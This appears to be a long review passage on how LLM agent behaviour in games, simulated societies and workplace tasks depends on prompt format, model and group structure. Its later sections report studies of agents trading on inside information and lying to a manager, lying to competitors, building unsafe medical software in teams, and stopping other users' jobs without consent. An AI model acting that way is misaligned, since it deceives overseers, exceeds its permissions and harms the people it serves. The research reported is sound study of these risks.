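In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ye and colleagues, each agent's prompt includes a persona, a short description of the character the agent should play. One version is a paragraph that opens "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff." In a second version, the same aim is the first item of a bullet list ("Maximize your long-term payoff"), and in a third it is a table row labelled "Goal". These are representation changes, because all three versions give the agent the same information.

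Under the prompt's rules, both players also receive 1 point if both defect. Replacing the 1 with a 4, or adding a persona that cares about the other player's points, would be a design change.

Ye and colleagues ran 30 ten-round games for each format. In May 2026 they reported that replacing the paragraph with the bullet list lowered cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points. In an appendix, they reported drops of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

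In October, Ye and colleagues published almost the same figures for the bullet list and added more detail on the table. The first two columns below show how much cooperation between two agents changed, in percentage points, when a list or table replaced the paragraph. The last two show the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, when one agent played against four simple programs: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection.

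| Model | List, two agents | Table, two agents | List, against programs | Table, against programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 27.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 31.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

With two agents, neither format raised cooperation in any model, so the direction of the effect carried over. The size of the effect varied between models, as did which format mattered more.

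The three personas are not perfectly equivalent. The list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, while the paragraph mentions staying competitive only in its closing words. The separate instruction might make an agent more aggressive, but the table contains it too, and two GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated about 97 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent with the list.

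The table did change GPT-5.2's behaviour against programs. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. An agent earns 3 points by cooperating with that program and 5 by defecting, so GPT-5.2 must have almost always cooperated when given the paragraph and almost always defected when given the table. A researcher who tested only pairs of agents would have concluded that the format made no difference to GPT-5.2's behaviour.

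Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between agents can amplify or dampen the effect of a format. Amplification is plausible, since one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect. However, agents in pairs were told that the other player was a model with the same kind of prompt, while agents facing a program were told that their opponent followed a fixed policy. So GPT-5.2 may simply exploit fixed policies and cooperate with models like itself.

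Other changes had smaller effects. Presenting the history of play as a narrative instead of a table lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points. A moral description of the game, in which players "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" each other, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and had no significant effect on Gemini or Claude. The moral description leaves out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which the standard description includes, and this could explain part of the increase.

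A third description presents cooperation as safer than defection. This is misleading, because a cooperator can end up with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. Claude's cooperation rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with this description than with the standard one, and DeepSeek's was 6.7 percentage points lower. Both differences are statistically significant.

### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

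Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each round, about 30 percent of the agents were active. They saw up to five recent posts from their neighbours and chose to post, repost, reply or do nothing. Because opinions never changed, the simulation could show whether agents engaged mostly with like-minded others, but not whether their views grew more extreme.

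The main measure compares the share of reposts and replies between agents of the same opinion group, $O$, with the share $E$ that would occur if agents ignored opinion:

$$r = \frac{O-E}{1-E}.$$

A value of 0 means that opinion makes no difference, and 1 means that agents engage only with their own group.

In the May study, GPT-5.2 agents in three networks with progressively more links between like-minded agents had average values of 0.14, 0.25 and 0.29. The share of interactions within groups rose from 46 percent in the first network to 54 percent in the other two. Ye and colleagues treat 50 percent as the point at which echo chambers begin. With three opinion groups, however, the share expected by chance was only about 35 to 39 percent, working back from the averages. Measured against chance, all three networks had mild echo chambers, and the extra links only made them stronger.

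Two of the May results did not reappear in October. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised GPT-5.2's value from 0.247 to 0.277, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October study by Ye and colleagues, more frequent activity raised GPT-5.2's value by 0.068, and the number of posts made practically no difference. The October study used a stricter statistical test, but that cannot explain why the estimated effect of more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001. The effect of more frequent activity is better supported than the effect of more posts, because it appeared in all four models in October, raising the value by 0.068 to 0.108.

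The October study also tested the persona format in this setting. Rewriting the persona from a list into prose increased interaction with other opinion groups by 5.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 agents and 2.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, but reduced it by 0.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and 7.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the effect of format had the same direction in all four model families.

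### Twelve models and five games

The broadest test of this kind comes from Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. It uses a test suite called SILICA and covers 9,115 runs with twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The suite has five parts:

- A prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds, with the usual payoffs.
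- A public goods game in which four agents each receive 20 points per round and get back 0.4 points for each point that anyone contributes. In one version, agents can also pay to punish one another.
- A set of one-shot bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one agent proposes how to split 100 points and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing.
- The 11–20 game, in which two agents each request a number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it. An agent that asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra.
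- A naming game with 24 agents and ten names, much like the one that Flint Ashery and colleagues used.

Bin Tareaf first ran each model under standard conditions, with 30 runs of each repeated game, and then changed one factor at a time, usually with ten runs per change. The next table shows results under the standard conditions, with contributions as percentages of the 20 points.

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution, first round | Contribution, last round | Runs that formed a convention |
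|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Phi-3 mini | 83% | 53% | 79% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% | 90% |
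| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% | 0% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73% | – | – | 100% |

Cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and both extremes occurred within the Qwen3 series. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed everything to the public good, so whether a model is cooperative can depend on the game. Model size does not explain the pattern, since larger Qwen3 models were contributing less by the end of the public goods game, while the larger Qwen2.5 model was contributing more.

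The option to punish affected models differently, as it had in the donor game. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, which never punished anyone.

### Which changes mattered

The representation changes included replacing agents' letters with names, writing the history as a narrative, adding summary statistics, listing the two actions in the opposite order, and putting the persona in a list or table. The design changes included selfish and prosocial personas, moral and risk-based descriptions, a shorter memory, a different group size, and an instruction to reason step by step.

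Design changes had a statistically significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons (50 percent), and representation changes did in 8 of 71 (11 percent). These figures cover only the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the naming game, because the one-shot games had just two runs per change. They also leave out comparisons in which every run gave the same result before and after the change. Including those comparisons, which are the most stable, would lower both percentages.

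Significant effects of representation were less common, but some were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation from 85 to about 27 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40 percentage points. Phi-3 mini formed a convention in 90 percent of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was written as a table. In the public goods game, changing the persona from a sentence to a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points.

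Giving Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B a self-interested persona reduced their cooperation to zero. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. If Bin Tareaf had included that request in the standard prompt, as many researchers do, Qwen3-8B would have ranked among the least cooperative models instead of the most cooperative.

Failures can depend on the prompt as much as successes do. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a naming convention under standard conditions but always formed one with the self-interested persona, possibly because the persona increased the influence of the points available for matching. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had formed conventions without such a persona in experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the 8B model's failures under standard conditions that Llama 3.1 agents cannot agree on names.

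The audit covers a narrow range of models. Seven of the twelve are Qwen models, none is a frontier model, and the only reasoning model completed just part of the tests. Bin Tareaf also ran four models in compressed form, which makes it harder to compare models by size. Frontier models might be less sensitive to the order of two actions, although a bullet list was enough to end most of the cooperation by GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than any model in the audit.

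### Agents that have read about the experiment

Language models learn from text that includes papers about the prisoner's dilemma and other classic games. An agent might therefore behave as participants in those papers did, or as the papers recommend, without working out what the situation calls for. A result could then reappear across many models because they were all trained on the same literature.

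Models can often infer what researchers are studying. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) collects 576 simulation studies. It gave the agents' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer the purpose of each simulation. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases, and in about 84 percent for studies of strategic games and social dilemmas. In a pilot, older models were right in 50.8 percent of cases, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the increase may come from the choice of studies as well as from better models.

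A model may recognise an experiment without knowing its details. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports a stricter check, in which researchers asked models about the rules of the games used in the study. None could reproduce the specific set-up. When asked about the bluffing game *Liar's Bar*, GPT-4.1 described an unrelated card game about drinks. The agents were therefore unlikely to be repeating a known result from that exact experiment, though they could still have drawn on general knowledge of similar games.

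Recognising a game may also have no effect on how a model plays it. When Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models separately whether they recognised each game, their answers did not predict how they played.

### The dispute over conventions

The naming game became the main test case for this problem. In their original experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every encounter, so agents could not agree just by picking the first one. They also left the letter A out of their main list, because agents overwhelmingly choose it when they can.

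One study found that a group can favour a letter that its members did not favour at the start. With the letters Q and M, agents showed no significant preference in their first encounter, but they treated the letters differently after failing to match. After failing with M and then Q, agents returned to M 85 percent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, they returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this gradually made M the more likely convention.

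Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first is that after two agents match, the software reduces each agent's list of names to the one that matched. This makes later matches on that name more likely for purely mechanical reasons, so it is no surprise that a convention forms.

Their second objection is that the agents may have learned beforehand how such games turn out. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, predicted that all the players would settle on one choice. The experiment therefore could not show whether the agents had formed a new convention or imitated published results.

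Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with strange symbols would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game as one solution. They also see promise in methods that look for signs of prior exposure inside a model or in how well it predicts a text, but they consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. *soft contamination* supports their doubt about disguises with evidence from another field. It reports that the training data of the open model Olmo 3 contained reworded equivalents of 76 percent of the problems in one coding test and all the problems in another. Training on such equivalents raised scores by up to 22 percentage points, so a model can benefit from having seen the same problem in different words.

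Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the pruning rule is a standard part of the naming game. It makes agreement easier for one pair but can make it harder for the whole population, since different pairs start with different names. The rule also treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some names win more often.

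In response to the second objection, Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that the models in Barrie and Törnberg's test described a game between two players. They then asked several models directly whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. Agents that do not know a population exists can hardly be repeating a known account of how populations reach agreement. The models also recommended that each agent keep its first successful name forever, which would leave the population split.

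They also cited the experiments in which a committed minority overturned a convention, and the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned one without such a minority. Neither outcome should happen if agents are following a script that ends in stable agreement.

The reply makes it unlikely that agents were reproducing the final outcome from memory, but it does not show where they got their rule for individual encounters. An agent that learned from game theory texts to repeat successes and adapt after failures could also help to form a convention, and it would also give way to a persistent minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents might know such a rule and do not regard this as a problem. That is reasonable if the claim is that AI agents can form conventions, because the agents do agree, wherever the rule came from. It would be a problem for a claim that AI agents form conventions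 for the same reasons as people, although people can also have prior knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the theoretical solution in coordination games.

### Changing the payoffs

Researchers can test whether an agent is calculating or relying on memory by keeping a familiar game but making its usual solution unprofitable. Bin Tareaf did this for several games. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder that rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing, so it should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above. People in the ordinary game often reject offers below about a third of the total. An agent that imitated them would accept 35 points, 5 fewer than it would get by rejecting.

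Only offers between about 30 and 40 points can distinguish imitation from calculation. In the first version of the test, the models made the offers, and seven of the nine never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each.

Only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, got the answer right. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95 percent of cases and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B moved part of the way, from rejecting offers of up to 25 to rejecting offers of up to 33. Qwen2.5-14B moved in the wrong direction, from rejecting offers of up to 33 to rejecting only those of up to 10, although a better alternative is a reason to reject more offers.

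Qwen3-32B fits the memory explanation best. It had no clear threshold for rejecting offers in the ordinary game. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it began to reject offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. That is close to how people behave in the ordinary game, but accepting 33 or 37 loses points in the altered one. Most of the other failures do not look like memory. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points when it could have had 40. That is neither how people play nor good strategy, so the model was probably not responding to the payoffs.

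The altered prisoner's dilemma also suggests that models rely on memory. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary game because the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only loses points. Three of the ten models tested showed this pattern, which suggests that they had learned a rule about final rounds and used it where it did not apply.

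### Shuffling the names

Bin Tareaf's naming game at first seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. Six models agreed so fast that the software registered a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest possible point. In the five models for which Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records, agents matched in each of the first 20 encounters, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving a known answer rather than negotiating one.

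But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. After noticing this in the transcripts, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The five models now took 75 to 129 encounters to agree. Seven of the eight models tested still formed a convention in all three of their runs. Qwen2.5-7B did so in only two, and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

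Some of the instant agreement therefore came from the order of the list or the treatment of unreadable answers. Both changed at once, so the test cannot separate their effects. But the five models still settled on the same name as before, so their agents also shared a preference for the name itself. Such a preference helps agents agree even without any memory of naming games.

This does not undermine the original study, which had shuffled the letters from the start and left out A, which Bin Tareaf's list included. Its individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no significant preference among the ten letters, but their populations still formed conventions. That is better evidence of agreement through interaction than the later test, where a shared favourite made the task easier.

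### Is sensitivity to content a defect?

Bin Tareaf argues that agents should respond to a prompt's content but not to its form. Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that matter to the situation under study from changes that do not. If moral language affects cooperation, a researcher should report the moral language the agents read, whereas an effect of bullet points would mean that the finding depends on an incidental choice of format.

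The argument works well for personas, because an agent told to be selfish should cooperate less, and one that ignored the instruction would be a poor tool. But Bin Tareaf's design changes also include asking agents to reason step by step and lowering the randomness setting, neither of which gives them information about the game. A 99-point drop in cooperation after a request to reason step by step is hard to defend as a reasonable response to content.

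Bin Tareaf also counts moral descriptions as design changes, while Ye and colleagues count them as representation changes, so the contrast between 50 and 11 percent depends partly on the classification. Even the order of two actions might suggest to an agent which one the researcher expects, but that would hardly justify a 58-point change.

A finding may not carry over to a new prompt even when the model responds reasonably to the changed content. In Rehm's fishery, adding one framing sentence raised agents' votes for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Gemma 2 agents cooperated in every round when given a neutral persona and in none when given a selfish one. Neither result is a mistake by the model, but the claim that Gemma 2 agents cooperate is true only with the neutral persona.

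Sensitivity to form is less common in these tests but harder for readers to detect. A paper on cooperation will normally mention that its agents had selfish personas. But according to Ye and colleagues, studies report persona format inconsistently and rarely test alternatives, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the agents read a paragraph or a list.

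## Deception, safety lapses and bargaining among agents at work

Companies mostly want agents for jobs such as writing software, managing a calendar or buying supplies, and a model's behavior in games may be a poor guide to its behavior in those jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated in about 70 percent of rounds in Affonso's games. But when agents built medical software in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a team of nine Opus 4.6 agents produced a much less safe program than a single Opus 4.6 agent did, while for Sonnet 4.6 using a team made almost no difference. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is a different task from building safe software, and these results suggest that findings about agents at work need their own tests.

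### Insider trading by one agent and by three

Onyame and colleagues simulated a trading firm in which public advice is to hold a stock, but a private tip reveals a coming merger. In one setting, a single agent decides whether to trade. In the other, three agents running the same model divide the job. Maya gathers the public and private information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides and reports the decision to the manager. The researchers combined five kinds of pressure, such as a threat of shutdown or a high risk of getting caught, with four system prompts that ranged from ethical to ruthless. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 2,000 runs per model and setting.

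The next table shows the percentage of all runs in which the agent made an improper trade, and the percentage in which it also hid the reason and kept hiding it when the manager asked.

| Model | Improper trade, one agent | Improper trade, three agents | Rise in points | Lasting deception, one agent | Lasting deception, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 72.2 | 40.0 | 20.7 | 58.8 |
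| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.0 | 87.5 | 47.5 | 37.1 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 78.6 | 51.4 | 23.5 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 25.9 | 57.1 | 31.2 | 22.9 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 14.7 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 10.4 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3 | 56.0 | 7.7 | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.7 | 70.3 | 10.6 | 58.5 | 62.9 |

All seven models made improper trades more often in teams than alone. The rate rose by 31 to 51 points for the five models based on Llama, but by only 8 to 11 points for Google's two Gemma models. The Gemma models had the highest rates alone, but Gemma 3 12B had the lowest rate in teams, so testing only single agents would have misidentified the riskiest models for teamwork.

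Among runs with an improper trade, the share in which the first report hid the reason was higher for teams in four models and lower in three. For Gemma 3 27B, it fell from 99.7 to 89.5 percent. Teams deceived the manager more often overall mainly because they traded improperly more often.

The 2,000 runs make each figure precise only for this scenario. One research team wrote every prompt, and all seven models received the same tip and the same three roles. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or to lie, but Maya's job included passing on private information, and Noah's was to turn what she sent into a recommendation. Elena may therefore have made her decision after a colleague had already treated the tip as usable. Adding a compliance officer to the team might shrink the effect in all seven models.

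Onyame and colleagues also tested a team in which all three agents shared one discussion, but only with Llama 3.1 8B. Under the threat of shutdown, lasting deception occurred in 24 percent of runs with one agent, 85 percent with the chain and 78 percent with the shared discussion. The threat itself also had a large effect. Combined with the ethical prompt, it led to improper trades in 10 percent of runs with one agent and 91 percent with three.

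The remedy carried over fairly well. The researchers trained each model further on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. Lasting deception fell in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and setting, and stayed about the same for single Llama 3.3 70B agents. The researchers report that a second stage of training, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's own answers, lowered it again in all 14, but their detailed figures include one small rise, from 10.8 to 11.7 percent, for teams of DeepSeek-Llama 8B. After both stages, the rate in teams ranged from 4 percent with Gemma 3 27B to 31 percent with Llama 3.1 70B.

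### Lying to competitors

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied lies between competitors, whereas the agents above lied to a manager. Its game is closer to the earlier experiments than to office work. Players build industry and armies, draw on a shared biosphere, and may attack one neighbour per turn. An attacker with five military units that faces a defender with three loses three units and can seize up to two units of industry. Everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. In some versions, agents announce their next attack and can see how well their neighbours' past announcements matched what those neighbours did.

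Agents made false announcements even when nothing in their instructions allowed lying. When the instructions did allow it, they lied more often, but mostly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayal. Agents that were told the current state of the biosphere lied less and used it up more slowly. Announcements lowered the risk of extinction but did not stop attacks.

The researchers also deceived the agents by telling them that green energy replenishes the biosphere, when in this game it only slows the loss. An agent that repeated this would have been mistaken rather than lying, so announcements about attacks are better evidence of deception. Those announcements support the weakest kind of claim, that agents can start lying without being told to. Some agents in Shi and colleagues' games also did so when they broke their word.

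### Teams that build software

Agents can also do harm without lying to anyone. In the first task from Srinivasan and colleagues, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

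The second task was a news recommender with a similar conflict, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The researchers compared one agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The most reliable remedy they tested had the manager write a document of safety requirements and made one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In the table, the safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. All figures are in percentage points.

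| Claude model | Sepsis: team's shortfall against one agent | Sepsis: team's gain from the remedy | News: team's shortfall against one agent | News: team's gain from the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 84.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 29.0 | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

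Teams scored lower than single agents in all ten comparisons, though the gap for Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task was negligible. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's gap on one task does little to predict its gap on another.

Combining a safety lead with the document improved safety in all ten cases, although it recovered only about a third of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. The safety lead alone lowered the safety score in three cases, and the document alone lowered it in one. Having agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help either.

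Some of the programs were also poor in absolute terms, which the gaps alone don't make obvious. A score cannot exceed 100 percent, so a gain of 84.2 points means that programs from the ordinary Mythos Preview teams caught at most about 16 percent of sepsis cases on average. By the same arithmetic, programs from single Mythos Preview agents caught at most about 75 percent, far below the 95 percent target, so an agent that is safer than a team may still be unfit for the job.

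Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that the gap between one agent and a team came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. The gap appeared in both tasks, but differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of its average size on the sepsis task and only 16 percent on the news task. The researchers assigned the team structures but not the behaviours, so the study leaves open whether the behaviours caused the gap, even on the sepsis task.

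In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than single Opus 4.1 agents, and the same was true to some extent for Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller for the other three models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on all three tasks, which they name as a limitation.

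### One agent for each user

The programmers in those teams shared a goal, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied people with separate requests who draw on the same resource. They compared one agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each person. They tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the "sol" and "terra" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max, though not all of them in every setting.

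All five models worked in a simulated clinic with a full calendar. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. Some patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, while for others the facts arrived over two to five calls. The table shows the percentage of urgent cases that the agents handled successfully.

| Model | Facts in one call: shared agent | Facts in one call: separate agents | Facts over several calls: shared agent | Facts over several calls: separate agents |
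|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

The shared agent did better every time, by 0.3 to 35.7 points. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of scenarios. While developing the clinic, the researchers screened each scenario to ensure a shared Sonnet 5 agent could succeed about 80 percent of the time. This was a sensible way to exclude cases that were too hard, but it also favoured jobs that suit a shared agent.

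Shared agents also did better in the other settings. When researchers' agents competed for an overnight computing budget, shared agents did clearly better with all five models once there were eight or sixteen users. When four models acted as personal assistants arranging group meals and trips, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Only the two Claude models were tested in the fourth setting, where programmers' agents tried to get code changes approved before a deadline. Shared agents delivered just over 90 percent of the best possible value, compared with about 80 percent for separate agents.

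Models failed in different ways. When agents competed for computing resources, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so Opus 5 may have completed less work for its users by leaving other users' jobs alone.

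The effect of messaging between agents was even less consistent. In the clinic, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded more often without messages (81.0 percent, compared with 69.5 percent with them), while GPT-5.6-terra's succeeded slightly less often (63.4 percent compared with 66.6). Clinic agents could still read shared patient notes when they couldn't message. The computing contest had no such notes, and Opus 5 agents there fell from 30 to 7 percent of the best possible result without messages.

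Paliskara and colleagues tested their remedies only on the two Claude models, and how well each remedy worked depended more on the setting than on the model. Adding a team leader raised scores in the computing contest at every group size. But letting only a leader place the group's meal order made previously failed runs no more likely to succeed than simply repeating them. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better: 73 percent of failed runs then succeeded for Opus 5 and 62 percent for Sonnet 5.

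In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates are higher than the shared agent's, but the shared agent never received those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents work better.

Remedies can fail when applied to another company's model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 with a model called Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Haiku agents all chose the same option with or without a number.

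### A market with real goods

All of these workplaces were simulations, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and property. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained on their behalf without consulting them again. In the binding run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

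Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In those runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

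The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

A field trial like this has variety that researchers rarely build into a simulation. The participants listed over 500 items, set their own prices and gave their agents their own instructions, including one to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The advantage of Opus therefore does not depend on one prompt or one invented product. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the advantage.

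Anthropic has weaker evidence for its conclusion that the model mattered much more than the bargaining style people asked for. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent paid an estimated $0.56 more, with a p-value of 0.778. That implies a 95 percent interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than switching to Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random. The result does not outweigh the large effects of wording in the pricing experiments.

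The trial also can't show whether stronger models generally get better deals. It compared only Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which come from the same company and differ in size, cost and training. Any of those differences, or some behavior peculiar to Haiku, could explain the prices. In Lee's market, DeepSeek's cheap model usually earned more than Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's profits also depend on which other models are in the market. Testing the general claim would take several pairs of stronger and weaker models from different companies, in markets where those companies' agents trade with one another.

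### Do effects carry over better at work?

In these results, the direction of an effect seems to carry over between models better in work tasks than in games. Groups did worse than single agents with all seven models in the trading firm, all five in both software tasks and all five in the clinic. But in the donor game, the option to punish made Claude populations richer and Gemini populations poorer. Outcome levels vary widely between models in both kinds of study. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes the simulated town of Emergence World, where all ten agents died within four days with Grok 4.1 Fast and none died with Gemini 3 Flash.

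The contrast comes partly from what researchers chose to compare. Many of the game results are levels, such as how often a model cooperates. When researchers tested one specific change in several models, its effect sometimes had a consistent direction in games too. The warning sentence in the fishery never shortened survival, and better relationships tended to increase peer-preservation, though the rates varied. Some comparisons at work also differed in direction between models, including the effect of messages in the clinic and the share of improper traders who hid their reasons.

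A difference between a group and a single agent may also be unusually easy to reproduce across models. In the clinic, a shared agent has every fact in front of it, while separate agents have to pass facts along and can lose them on the way. That would be harder for almost any model, so the models could agree because of how the work is organised, even if they share no tendency to behave worse in groups. This explanation fits the trading firm less well, since Elena received everything her colleagues had written and still traded improperly more often than an agent working alone.

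There are few studies, and the researchers did not choose their tasks at random. Onyame and colleagues adapted a scenario in which Scheurer and colleagues had already shown a single model trading on inside information and lying about it. Srinivasan and colleagues took their tasks from an earlier paper, by several of the same people, that had found teams to be less safe. That paper found the safety gap in consulting proposals with Opus 4.1. In the new tests, Opus 4.1 again had a clear gap, while most of the newer models had smaller ones. One would expect this pattern if researchers had chosen a task because one model did badly at it.

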